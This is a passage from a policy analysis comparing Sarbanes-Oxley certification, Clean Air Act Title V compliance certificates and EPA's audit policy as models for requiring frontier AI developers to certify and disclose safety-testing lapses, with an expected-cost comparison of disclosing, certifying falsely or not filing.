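The 32.4% figure covers only companies that had to restate their accounts, so it isn't the disclosure rate for all companies with weak controls. Including companies that reported a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error would raise the rate, and including those that hid a weakness and never had to restate would lower it.

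### Companies that disclosed fared worse after a restatement

If the SEC and investors punished companies for not reporting material weaknesses, those that had reported them should have fared better when they later restated their financial statements. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) tested this in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, using 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, including 314 that admitted a weakness only when they restated. So about 30% of the 448 companies that eventually admitted a weakness did so in time to warn investors.

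The researchers adjusted for the size of the error, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted to the restatement. The table gives the results reported in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*.

| What happened to the company | Companies that had disclosed a weakness, compared with those that had not |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% more likely |
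| Class action by investors | 5 to 10% more likely |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% more likely |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% more likely |

The pattern held in the subset of cases with evidence of intentional misreporting. The evidence on SEC sanctions was weaker than the rest.

The researchers explain that a manager who has publicly reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that he didn't know about it, because the disclosure is evidence that he did. A manager who reported nothing can still say the error surprised him.

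Other explanations are possible. In the earlier study, companies in poor financial health were more likely to disclose, and a struggling company may attract lawsuits and lose its chief executive whatever it discloses. A company that reported a weakness and still had to restate may also have failed to fix a problem it knew about, which deserves a harsher response than an honest oversight. The adjustments can only partly address these concerns.

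The study also leaves out the main benefit of disclosure. A company that reports a weakness may fix it sooner and never have to restate. The results therefore show that disclosure brought no leniency once accounts proved wrong, but not that companies were better off staying silent from the start. The lack of leniency is still a serious flaw, because a finance chief who expects trouble has little reason to think an early admission will help her.

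Later work suggests the disclosures contain useful information. A 2017 study of auditors' opinions found that companies with reported material weaknesses were more likely to have fraud come to light afterwards. Its co-author Ege told the American Accounting Association (2017) that this link might explain why some companies are reluctant to report weaknesses. He also thought regulators should "think extra hard" before cutting back the auditor requirement.

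### Whether investors learned anything from the signatures

On 27 June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 688 large companies to certify their accounts by 14 August. This gave researchers a clear date on which to test whether investors valued the certifications.

*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant share-price reaction when companies certified, or on the day after the deadline for companies that had failed to certify. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad.

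*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion about the same order, finding that share prices rose on average for companies whose officers certified. Shares in the forty-two bank holding companies that received the order also gained 0.3 to 0.6% more than expected on the day of certification. The gains were related to features that make a bank hard for outsiders to judge, such as risky lending. Investors may therefore learn somewhat more from certification when a company is opaque than when they already understand it, in which case they learn little.

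Share prices are a poor test of whether certification makes officers more careful, though. An executive who expected to sign in August might have corrected the accounts in July, and the share price might not move on the day of signing. Companies that certified voluntarily under a different system were less likely to inflate their earnings, according to *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014). But companies with honest accounts may be more willing to volunteer, so this is weak evidence that signing changed anyone's conduct.

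### Leaving the system

Some companies avoided the new duties by "going dark", meaning they stopped reporting to the SEC while investors continued to trade their shares. A company could do this if it had fewer than 300 registered shareholders. Many could meet that limit because a broker holding shares for thousands of clients may appear on the register as a single holder.

The number of companies that went dark rose from 67 in 2002 to 198 in 2003, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?*. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why do firms go dark?*, attribute the spike largely to Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2004, the steel manufacturer Niagara posted healthy increases in sales and earnings and, minutes later, announced that it was going dark.

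Leuz and colleagues found two motives for going dark. Many of the companies had poor prospects and could not easily afford the higher compliance costs. At others, particularly those with weak governance, controlling insiders seem to have wanted less outside scrutiny. Share prices fell sharply when companies went dark, but the fall alone does not show the motive, because investors would mark down both companies in trouble and companies with something to hide.

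Foreign companies found it harder to leave until the SEC simplified the procedure in 2007, after which departures jumped. *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* found that the companies that left were growing more slowly and needed less capital than those that stayed. A company that still needs American investors has a strong reason to put up with the rules.

### Staying below the threshold

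Companies could also stay in the system but avoid section 404. Between 2003 and 2008, the SEC repeatedly postponed the section for companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies deliberately stayed below that threshold. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news, which would tend to lower the share price and therefore the float.

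Small companies would go to this trouble because of the cost of compliance. According to figures in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, the median audit fee among companies that filed control reports for 2004 was 1.14% of revenue for those worth less than $75 million and 0.13% for those worth more than $1 billion.

The effect was probably modest. The number of companies just below the threshold was only slightly higher than expected without avoidance, and the excess had almost vanished by the 2010 to 2015 period. However, this count doesn't measure how much investment companies gave up to stay below the threshold.

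### The 2026 proposals and newly listed AI developers

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from section 404's requirement for an auditor's opinion on their controls. Under the proposal, summarised in *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), the requirement would apply only to companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and at least 60 months of reporting history. It now generally applies from a public float of $75 million. About 81% of public companies would fall outside the new requirement, though they account for only 6.5% of the total public float. Officers would still sign their certificates, and management would still assess the controls.

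The five-year wait matters most for frontier developers. Some belong to companies that have been listed for years, such as Google and Meta, but others have only recently listed or filed to do so. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, listed earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, and Anthropic was seeking $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but Sam Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead for now because of safety risks.

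Anthropic described itself as a "non-accelerated filer" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October. Companies in that category are normally small, but it also includes newly public companies of any value. Under the current rules, a large company leaves the category about a year after going public. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* confirms that the proposal would extend this period from 12 months to 60, so SpaceX and Anthropic could go without an outside opinion on their financial controls for about five years.

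Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected to this in a letter to the SEC. He calculated that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the auditor's opinion, or 58% of those that now obtain one. They include GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion, because it separated from General Electric too recently to meet the five-year test. He also rejected the SEC's reassurance that most of the market by value would remain covered, arguing that the existing rules protect investors in each company, not only in the market as a whole. He seems right about very large new companies. Companies are usually exempted because the cost is heavy for their size, and that can't be true of a company worth a trillion dollars.

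A separate proposal would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Officers at companies that took this option would certify two periodic reports a year instead of four. Neither proposal was final in late November. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027.

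### What a listed developer's officers already certify about safety

Skipping a power-grid evaluation could affect what a company's officers certify under section 302, because disclosure controls cover everything the company has to tell investors. It is not a weakness in financial controls, because it doesn't make the accounts wrong.

The SEC applied this to a security failure in 2021, when the title insurer First American paid about $490,000 to settle charges over its disclosure controls. Its executives had made public statements about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, unaware that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and not fixed it. The invented developer would be in a similar position if it told investors in its annual report that it tests every model before release, while its testing team knew that some models went untested.

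General warnings would not necessarily protect it. The Los Angeles Times reported that nearly a third of Anthropic's 261-page draft prospectus concerned risks, including the risk that its models will behave in harmful ways. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing as hypothetical a risk that has already occurred. A developer that knew of the missing test and warned only that its staff "may fail" to complete evaluations could face the same argument, if the lapse was important enough to investors. Investors may not care about a lapse that endangers people outside the company but is unlikely to cost it money, so the argument may not apply to such a lapse.

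### Which findings could apply to frontier developers

The combined statement would transfer fairly easily to frontier AI developers. Officers could certify that the developer's safety reports are accurate and separately say whether its release process works. An officer who reported a weak process would not be admitting that the developer broke its framework, which California penalises, so she would have less to fear than if she disclosed noncompliance.

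The harder problem is deciding what counts as a working process. Most listed companies judge their financial controls against the same published framework, and Sarbanes-Oxley created a public board that inspects the audit firms. Like the Illinois auditors, a frontier developer's officers would have no settled standard to apply, and a regulator would struggle to prove the officers' conclusion wrong.

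We can learn very little about AI developers from the percentages in the studies of restatements, because there are too few developers for a similar statistical comparison and their officers answer to different regulators. But Rice and colleagues' explanation for the penalties does not depend on accounting. An officer who has reported a broken release process will find it hard to claim in a later lawsuit that a dangerous release surprised her. The earlier finding about companies that need outside capital is also worrying, because Anthropic alone plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips.

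AI safety also lacks an equivalent of the financial restatement. Accounting rules forced companies to correct their published figures, which let researchers identify those that had wrongly called their controls effective. New York's law does not expressly require a developer to correct a false claim it discovers in an old transparency report, so the claim may never come to light. Requiring public corrections would help outsiders check old certificates, though it would also give developers a reason not to look for errors.

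Developers trying to avoid certification would probably reorganise rather than leave the stock market. Going private wouldn't exempt them from California's or New York's law, because the thresholds depend on computing power and revenue. The cost of a certificate would also be trivial for a company that spends billions on training. Georgiev's example of GE Vernova shows how a business can become "new" again when its parent separates from it. New York counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but a laboratory sold to new owners would no longer be an affiliate of the old company. It might then fall below the $500 million threshold while holding the most capable model its former parent had built.

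## Clean Air Act permits and the EPA audit policy: reasonable inquiry and reduced penalties

Under New York's cybersecurity rule, a bank with even one material failure cannot certify compliance for that year. Title V of the US Clean Air Act requires large sources of air pollution, such as refineries and power stations, to have an operating permit that collects their air pollution requirements in one document. Every year, a senior official reports separately on whether the plant met each requirement. State agencies issue most of these permits under rules set by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA also has an audit policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations of federal environmental law.

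### One form for compliance and deviations

The eCFR's *§ 70.6 Permit content* requires the certificate to list each permit term it covers, how the plant checked that term, and whether compliance was continuous or intermittent. The certificate must also identify each deviation, meaning each failure to meet a term. A refinery with 300 permit terms might report continuous compliance with 297 and intermittent compliance with three. Its official can truthfully sign that certificate because she vouches only for the report's accuracy.

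The required detail extends to individual pieces of equipment. If a plant has one boiler in continuous compliance with a limit and another in intermittent compliance, it must list the limit separately for each on the form from DOEE, the District of Columbia's environment department.

In 1997, EPA tried to stop requiring plants to state whether their compliance was continuous or intermittent. Its new rule instead asked whether their checking methods produced continuous or intermittent data, so the regulator would have learned about a plant's instruments but not whether the plant had complied. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. According to EPA's later account, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that the change was contrary to the statute.

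If frontier developers had to file a similar form on their frameworks, part of the invented developer's filing might look like this:

| Commitment | How the developer checked | Status | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the power-grid evaluation before every release | Compared release dates with test results | Intermittent | No result for the third model |
| Review the framework once a year | Read the minutes of the review | Continuous | None |
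| Restrict access to model weights | Examined the access logs | Continuous | None |

The second column would make vague promises awkward. A developer that had promised only "appropriate testing" would have to explain how it checked that its testing was appropriate. Title V plants rarely face this difficulty because their permits specify how to monitor each requirement.

The certificate has no materiality test, so nobody at the plant has to decide whether a deviation was important enough to mention. This makes the list longer, and the regulator must sort through it. Listing a deviation also admits less than New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance does, because under EPA's rules for the permits it issues itself, a deviation is not always a violation.

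The regulator should know about most deviations before the annual certificate arrives. Plants must send monitoring reports at least every six months and report deviations promptly, with the probable cause and any corrective action. The permitting agency decides what "prompt" means for each kind of deviation. Under a similar duty, the hypothetical developer might have to report the missing evaluation within days or weeks of the employee's discovery in November, instead of the following spring.

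eCFR's *§ 70.5 Permit applications* requires a compliance schedule for a plant that is already violating a requirement when it receives its permit. The schedule is firmer than the remediation plan a New York bank has to write. It contains an enforceable sequence of steps with milestones, and the plant must send certified progress reports at least every six months and explain any missed date. The schedule doesn't excuse the violation in the meantime.

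### What a reasonable inquiry involves

A "responsible official", such as a vice-president or a senior plant manager, must certify that every application, report and certificate under Title V is true, accurate and complete, based on "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". The signature form from EPA (2016) uses the same words and adds "under penalty of law". The regulation does not define a reasonable inquiry, but other rules and cases give a fair idea of what one requires.

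The official must use at least the monitoring methods the permit specifies, so she can't ignore the meters and rely on her staff's general assurance that all is well. She must also disclose any other important information she has. Suppose a smokestack passes its annual test, but she knows that operators switched off a filter between tests. If she certified continuous compliance and mentioned only the test, she would be omitting material information.

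The inquiry also has limits. In its 1995 White Paper, a guidance document on permit applications, EPA said that applicants did not have to reconsider their earlier decisions about which requirements applied to them. It still expected them to correct past noncompliance when they discovered it.

Judges have interpreted very similar words in Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. When EPA adopted the Title V rule in 1992, Rule 11 required anyone who signed a court filing to have a belief "formed after reasonable inquiry". In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a publisher accused a competitor of copying its directory and listed ten entries containing errors that the competitor had supposedly reproduced. A judge's clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten entries had no errors. The Supreme Court upheld financial sanctions against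 the publisher and held that an honest belief is not enough unless the inquiry was objectively reasonable.

By analogy, an officer who could have found a failure by checking the records for an hour will struggle to argue that her inquiry was reasonable. According to the advisory committee's notes on Rule 11, reasonableness also depends on how much time the signer had and whether he had to rely on someone else for the facts. Both factors count against a company officer, who has months to prepare and can order employees to answer questions. The analogy is imperfect because Rule 11 exists to deter baseless lawsuits, and a court might expect something different from the manager of a refinery with hundreds of permit terms.

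EPA's guidance on its audit policy also bears on how far an officer should look after finding one failure. EPA (2021) explains that a company that finds a violation at one plant can infer that others with the same equipment and operations may have it too, but may need to investigate first if the equipment differs. This reasoning would apply to the invented developer if all four models went through the same release process.

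### False, incomplete and missing certificates

Section 113(c)(2) of the Clean Air Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly make a false certification or omit material information. Prosecutors can also use more general laws. Pelican Refining, which ran a refinery in Louisiana, pleaded guilty in 2011 to felonies under the Act and to obstruction of justice for sending the state false deviation reports. The $12 million it paid also covered how it had operated the refinery.

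An official who signs carelessly, without knowing that the certificate is false, has not committed the crime in section 113(c)(2). The company may still have broken its permit, which requires a certificate based on reasonable inquiry, and any breach of a permit violates the Act. A company may also break its permit by filing late or not at all. Civil penalties can exceed $120,000 a day for each violation, although settlements are usually much smaller. The agency may also revoke the permit or refuse to renew it.

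Regulators are better equipped to catch a false Title V certification than California or New York is to catch a false claim by a frontier developer. Inspectors may enter the plant, copy its records and take samples, and the plant must keep its monitoring data for at least five years.

Citizens can also sue to enforce most permit terms. Environmental groups that sued ExxonMobil over its complex in Baytown, Texas, relied heavily on the company's own emissions records. They won a $14.25 million penalty, which a federal appeals court upheld in December 2024. A plant that reports honestly may therefore give its neighbours, as well as its regulator, evidence to use against it. New York banks face less of this risk because DFS does not publish their filings.

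Under Title V, a plant has a defence if a sudden event beyond its control makes it exceed certain emission limits, provided that it was operating properly, tried to limit the emissions and notified the agency within two working days. EPA removed this defence in 2023, but the current regulation contains it again. Careless operation and operator error don't qualify, so a similar defence would not help a developer whose team skipped a test because it ran short of time.

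### How the audit policy reduces penalties

EPA introduced the audit policy in 1995, revised it in 2000 and still applies it. In *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, D'Angelo and Green (2025) write that the agency now appears to favour self-disclosure and compliance assistance over adversarial enforcement.

An environmental penalty generally has two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that recovers what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions doesn't pay the gravity part, according to EPA. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off that part. EPA may still collect the part based on savings, though it can waive it if the savings are insignificant.

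Suppose a violation would normally carry a $200,000 gravity-based penalty and saved the company $50,000. Without the policy, the company would owe $250,000. It would owe $100,000 with the 75% reduction and at most $50,000 with the full reduction.

The table applies the conditions to the skipped evaluation, as if a similar policy existed for frontier developers.

| Condition | What it requires | The skipped evaluation |
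|---|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | An audit or compliance management system found the violation | Met if the employee's search was part of such a system |
| Voluntary discovery | The company did not find it through legally required monitoring, sampling or auditing | Probably not met if she was preparing a compulsory annual filing |
| Prompt disclosure | Written disclosure within 21 days of discovery | The developer must report by early or mid-December |
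| Independent discovery | Disclosure before a regulator would probably have found the violation, on its own or through an outsider | Probably met |
| Correction | Repair within 60 days of discovery, in most cases | The developer runs the missing test |
| Prevention | Steps to stop it happening again | The release software blocks models with missing results |
| No repeats | No closely related violation at the same facility in three years, or as part of a pattern across facilities in five | Met if this is the first such lapse |
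| No excluded violations | No serious actual harm, possible imminent and substantial danger, or breach of an order or consent agreement | Depends on what the model did and could do |
| Cooperation | The company helps EPA | Up to the developer |

The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. EPA judges this by what a prudent person with the same information would have believed. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by keeping the news from its executives. It can disclose that it "may have" broken the law without admitting that it did. A lawyer can approve that statement more easily than an acknowledgment of noncompliance under New York's rule.

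Some violations can't be undone because the deadline has passed, such as failing to run a test before a release. EPA may still reduce the penalty if the company performs the task late, takes any other steps needed to remedy the violation and prevents a recurrence.

If the company meets the conditions, EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution, whether or not the discovery was systematic. But the policy applies only to settlements, so a company that contests the case cannot ask a judge to apply the reduction.

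### When a compulsory certificate rules out the reduction

EPA generally does not treat a violation as voluntarily discovered if a plant finds it while preparing its Title V compliance certification. The regulations already require the plant to check its compliance, so it gets no penalty reduction for doing so. A legal duty to *report* a violation doesn't disqualify the plant from a reduction, as long as the discovery was voluntary.

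There are narrow exceptions, such as when a plant discovers and discloses a violation well before it applies for a permit. EPA may reduce the penalty in that case if the application did not prompt the search. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a group that campaigns for business-friendly law, complained that this guidance was "not crystal clear" because it covered the application process but not violations that plants find at other times. The complaint has some merit, because a company can't respond to an incentive if it doesn't know whether it qualifies.

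The exclusion would cause a larger problem if a legislature combined New York's two-way filing with EPA's reductions. Officers would find many of the company's failures while preparing the compulsory annual statement, and none of those failures would qualify for a reduction. Because the regulator depends on those officers for an honest account, a law could allow a smaller reduction for these failures and keep the larger one for companies that look earlier. There is also a case for giving no reward to companies that only do what the law requires.

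### Companies disclose more when regulators are watching

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, built a data set of disclosures under the audit policy to study how enforcement affects a company's decision to disclose. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or an enforcement action, if EPA had targeted them for extra scrutiny, or if they received immunity for the violations they disclosed.

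EPA has deliberately used the threat of inspections to encourage disclosure. According to Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, it wrote to small steel mills inviting them to disclose violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections". They also cite a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel, which found that companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations were more likely to be in industries and regions with many inspections than companies whose violations regulators had uncovered.

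Fear of getting caught is the natural explanation, but there may be others. Inspectors tend to visit plants they already suspect, and those plants may have more violations to disclose. An inspection can also alert managers to problems they had missed. Still, the pattern holds for several kinds of scrutiny, and the steel mills knew in advance that inspectors were coming.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no agency an express power to inspect, so a developer that hides a skipped test runs less risk of being caught than a refinery that hides a broken filter. Lower penalties for disclosure would probably produce fewer disclosures from developers than they have from polluters, unless audits or whistleblowers made detection more likely.

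### Whether disclosure predicts better compliance

A company may disclose a violation to tell the regulator that it has a good system for finding violations, or to look cooperative. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested which was more common by examining what regulators and companies did after disclosures.

Regulators treated disclosure as a good sign and shifted their enforcement effort away from companies that had disclosed violations. Those companies later improved both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance, and Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter scrutiny was warranted.

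Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations of various laws between 1997 and 2003. In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short studied regulation under the Clean Air Act and measured later compliance by the violations on each facility's record. But inspectors who visit a plant less often, or who have come to trust it, will record fewer violations even if the plant behaves no better. In the 2008 version, Toffel and Short looked at abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which is a better test because the number of releases doesn't depend on an inspector's goodwill. These events became less frequent at facilities that had committed to police themselves.

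However, the 2008 version found strong evidence of this improvement only at facilities with clean records, and none at facilities with a history of problems. A regulator would therefore be unwise to relax its scrutiny of a company with a poor record after it makes one disclosure.

These studies also can't show that disclosing made companies behave better. Companies chose whether to disclose, and one that had just hired a capable environmental manager might have disclosed more and polluted less because of that hire. Regulators can still use disclosure to decide where to send inspectors if it reliably indicates good management, but a legislature can't conclude from these studies that a new disclosure duty would improve conduct. If the law required every developer to file, filing would also no longer distinguish one developer from another.

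### Do companies disclose only small failures?

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the audit policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Disclosed violations were more likely than those EPA found to concern reporting, and less likely to concern emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico questioned EPA's claim that the policy's track record showed its success.

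EPA's later figures are consistent with this. Between 1995 and 2020, more than 10,000 entities disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities under the audit policy and its companion policies, and EPA (2021) reports that more than half of the violations concerned reporting under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. EPA refused a penalty reduction because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One of those cases involved the evacuation of a neighbourhood and another the death of an employee. This exclusion applied to too few violations to explain why most disclosures were minor, though it may have discouraged some companies from disclosing serious ones.

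In the policy's defence, some disclosures were serious, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and failures to install required pollution controls. Reporting failures can matter too, because firefighters use these reports to learn which chemicals are inside a burning building. The comparison with ordinary enforcement may also exaggerate the difference, because inspectors look for serious violations, so the cases they bring are probably worse than the average undiscovered violation. If most undiscovered violations are minor, most honest disclosures will be minor too.

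Even so, Pfaff and Sanchirico seem right that the policy does little to get companies to disclose their worst violations. A company with an expensive problem has more to lose by disclosing, since EPA can still collect what the company saved by not complying and require a costly repair. EPA's online disclosure system, which opened in 2015, may have made this worse. It automatically sends some companies with routine violations a notice that resolves the matter. Companies with serious violations most need that assurance but are more likely to receive only a letter saying that EPA will decide whether they qualify if it ever considers enforcement.

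The claim that companies disclose trivial violations to win leniency is harder to prove because it concerns their motives. Regulators inspected disclosing companies less, so the strategy could work. But the drop in toxic releases at facilities with clean records suggests that many of those companies were not disclosing to hide worse conduct.

A skipped safety evaluation would look like a paperwork failure in this data because it releases nothing and hurts nobody. Yet it could be a developer's most important lapse that year. A regulator that copied the audit policy for AI would have to judge a missing test by the danger the test was meant to detect. It should also hesitate to reduce its scrutiny of a developer for disclosing ten late documents.

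## Comparing the incentives to certify, disclose or not file

A developer that discovers it skipped a safety test has very different duties under the regimes described so far. The first table compares who must report, what they must admit and who signs.

| Regime | Who reports | Must the report disclose noncompliance? | Inquiry or evidence required | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York cybersecurity rule | Financial company | Yes, if material | Documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance | Chief executive and CISO |
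| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | No | None, but the good-faith exception covers only reasonable statements | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Outside auditor | Yes, material deviations | Generally accepted auditing standards | Lead auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Outside auditor | Yes, material deviations | Audit with access to records, staff and systems | Lead auditor |
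| EU code of practice | Developer that signed the code | Only in an internal record, which the AI Office can request | An "appropriate" assessment | None |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Listed company | Yes, material weaknesses in controls | Officers evaluate the controls | Chief executive and chief financial officer |
| Clean Air Act, Title V | Large source of air pollution | Yes, every deviation | Reasonable inquiry | Responsible official |

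The second table gives the consequences.

| Regime | Public? | Penalty for a false statement | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York cybersecurity rule | No | DFS sets it case by case | DFS sets it case by case |
| California SB 53 | No compliance filing exists | Up to $1 million | None, because no compliance filing exists |
| New York RAISE Act | No compliance filing exists | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None, because no compliance filing exists |
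| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for the developer; none for the auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for having no audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million a day for a misrepresentation in a post-assessment report | Up to $1 million a day for having no audit |
| EU code of practice | Summaries only | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading the Commission | None for breaking the code itself |
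| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | SEC action; up to 20 years in prison if willful | SEC action and possible loss of registration |
| Clean Air Act, Title V | Yes | Up to two years in prison if knowing; civil penalties | Civil penalties that can exceed $120,000 a day |

In California and New York, a developer can avoid any penalty for a false compliance statement by making no statement. The example below therefore adds a hypothetical annual compliance filing to California's SB 53 and applies the law's existing fines to it.

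### What each option costs

Suppose the officers of the invented developer know that staff released the third model without the power-grid evaluation, and they agree that the lapse is material. They can disclose it, certify compliance falsely or file nothing. A company that cared only about money would choose the option with the lowest expected cost:

- Disclosing costs *sF + R + L*. *F* is the fine for skipping the test, *s* is the chance that the Attorney General seeks that fine after a disclosure, *R* is the cost of the repair, and *L* is the cost of publicity and lawsuits.
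- Certifying falsely costs *p(F + G + R + H)*. The company pays only if the state finds out, which has probability *p*. It then also owes a fine for the false certificate, *G*, and its publicity and legal costs are *H*, which is larger than *L* because it lied.
- Filing nothing costs *N + n(F + R + H)*. *N* is the fine for not filing, and *n* is the chance that the state then discovers the skipped test. For simplicity, *H* is the same here as for a false certificate.

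Disclosure is cheaper than a false certificate when

*p > (sF + R + L) / (F + G + R + H)*

and it is the cheapest option overall if it also costs less than filing nothing.

The three fines in this table are SB 53's real maximum, as given in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The other numbers are invented.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Fine for the skipped test (*F*) | $1 million, the statutory maximum |
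| Fine for a false certificate (*G*) | $1 million, the statutory maximum |
| Fine for not filing (*N*) | $1 million, the statutory maximum |
| Repair (*R*) | $0.5 million |
| Publicity and lawsuits after a disclosure (*L*) | $2 million |
| Publicity and lawsuits after the state discovers the lapse (*H*) | $6 million |
| Chance of a fine after a disclosure (*s*) | 50% |
| Chance of discovery after a false certificate (*p*) | 10% |
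| Chance of discovery after not filing (*n*) | 30% |

With these numbers, disclosing costs $3 million and filing nothing costs $3.25 million. Certifying falsely has an expected cost of only $850,000, a 10% chance of losing $8.5 million. Disclosing becomes cheaper than lying only if the developer thinks it has at least a 35% chance of getting caught.

The calculation leaves out that many executives would refuse to sign a false certification to save their employer $2 million. It also uses maximum fines, although actual fines depend on severity. The calculation can't predict what a particular developer would do, but it is useful for working out which changes to the law would matter.

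The RAISE Act's registration penalty is $1,000 a day (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), or $365,000 a year. It does not apply to compliance certificates. If a state set a fine of that size for a missing compliance filing, filing nothing would cost about $2.6 million in the example, less than disclosing. A developer unwilling to lie could then pay the fine instead of disclosing its noncompliance.

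### Larger fines help mainly if they punish the lie

Both states considered much larger fines. California's legislature cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that earlier versions of New York's bill had fines starting at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

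Restoring California's $10 million maximum for every violation would lower the chance of detection needed to make disclosure cheaper than lying only from 35% to 28%. A false certificate would cost the developer $2.65 million, but disclosing would cost $7.5 million, because the developer would also risk a larger fine for the lapse it admitted.

Raising only the fine for a false certificate works better. If the developer risked $30 million for lying but still $1 million for the skipped test, the false certificate would cost $3.75 million and disclosure would be the cheapest option. A legislature that wants honest filings should therefore make the penalty for lying much larger than the penalty for the breach.

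*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a simpler version of this calculation to data protection in India. In its example, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A violation risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, with a 15% chance that a breach happens and the regulator detects and punishes it. The expected cost of violating is therefore 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying, and a 2.9% chance would be enough to make compliance worthwhile. The study concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. That makes sense when the fine is 25 times the cost of compliance, but it doesn't hold for SB 53 in the example above, where the maximum fine is half the cost of the publicity and lawsuits that would follow an honest disclosure.

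### The decision whether to look

The officers usually have to decide first whether to search the records, because they don't yet know whether a test is missing. Suppose a proper search costs $100,000 and they think there is a 25% chance that the developer skipped an important test during the year. They can sign without searching, search and disclose whatever they find, or search and hide it.

Under a knowledge standard, officers who never checked whether a test was run have not knowingly made a false statement, so the developer risks a fine for skipping the test but not for the false certificate. Under a reasonable-inquiry standard, it risks both fines. The table shows the expected costs if the chance of detection is 10% and the fine for a false certificate is either $1 million or $30 million.

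| What the officers do | Knowledge standard, $1 million | Reasonable inquiry, $1 million | Knowledge standard, $30 million | Reasonable inquiry, $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign without looking | $0.19 million | $0.21 million | $0.19 million | $0.94 million |
| Look and disclose | $0.85 million | $0.85 million | $0.85 million | $0.85 million |
| Look and hide | $0.31 million | $0.31 million | $1.04 million | $1.04 million |

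Under the knowledge standard, signing without checking for compliance is cheapest, however large the fine for lying. A larger fine makes not checking more attractive relative to checking and hiding noncompliance, because only an officer who knows the truth can be fined. The reasonable-inquiry standard removes this advantage, but with a $1 million fine it adds only about $25,000 to the cost of not checking. Checking and disclosing becomes cheapest only when the law combines a duty to inquire with a large penalty. California's good-faith exception is close to a reasonable-inquiry standard, but the state's fine is at the low end.

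A regulator could strengthen the duty by asking for records of the developer's inquiry. Showing that a developer has no record of a search is much easier than finding a missing test among thousands of results. If the developer did search, the record would list the missing result, so officers would have to falsify the record too in order to lie safely.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) explains why larger fines can discourage companies from monitoring their own staff. If a company is liable for its employees' crimes regardless of how hard it tried to prevent them, monitoring deters employees but also produces evidence that makes the government more likely to convict the company. When the effect of that evidence is stronger than the deterrent effect, a company facing higher fines will monitor less. A developer has the same problem when an employee's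 search for missing tests leaves messages and spreadsheets that a state could later subpoena.

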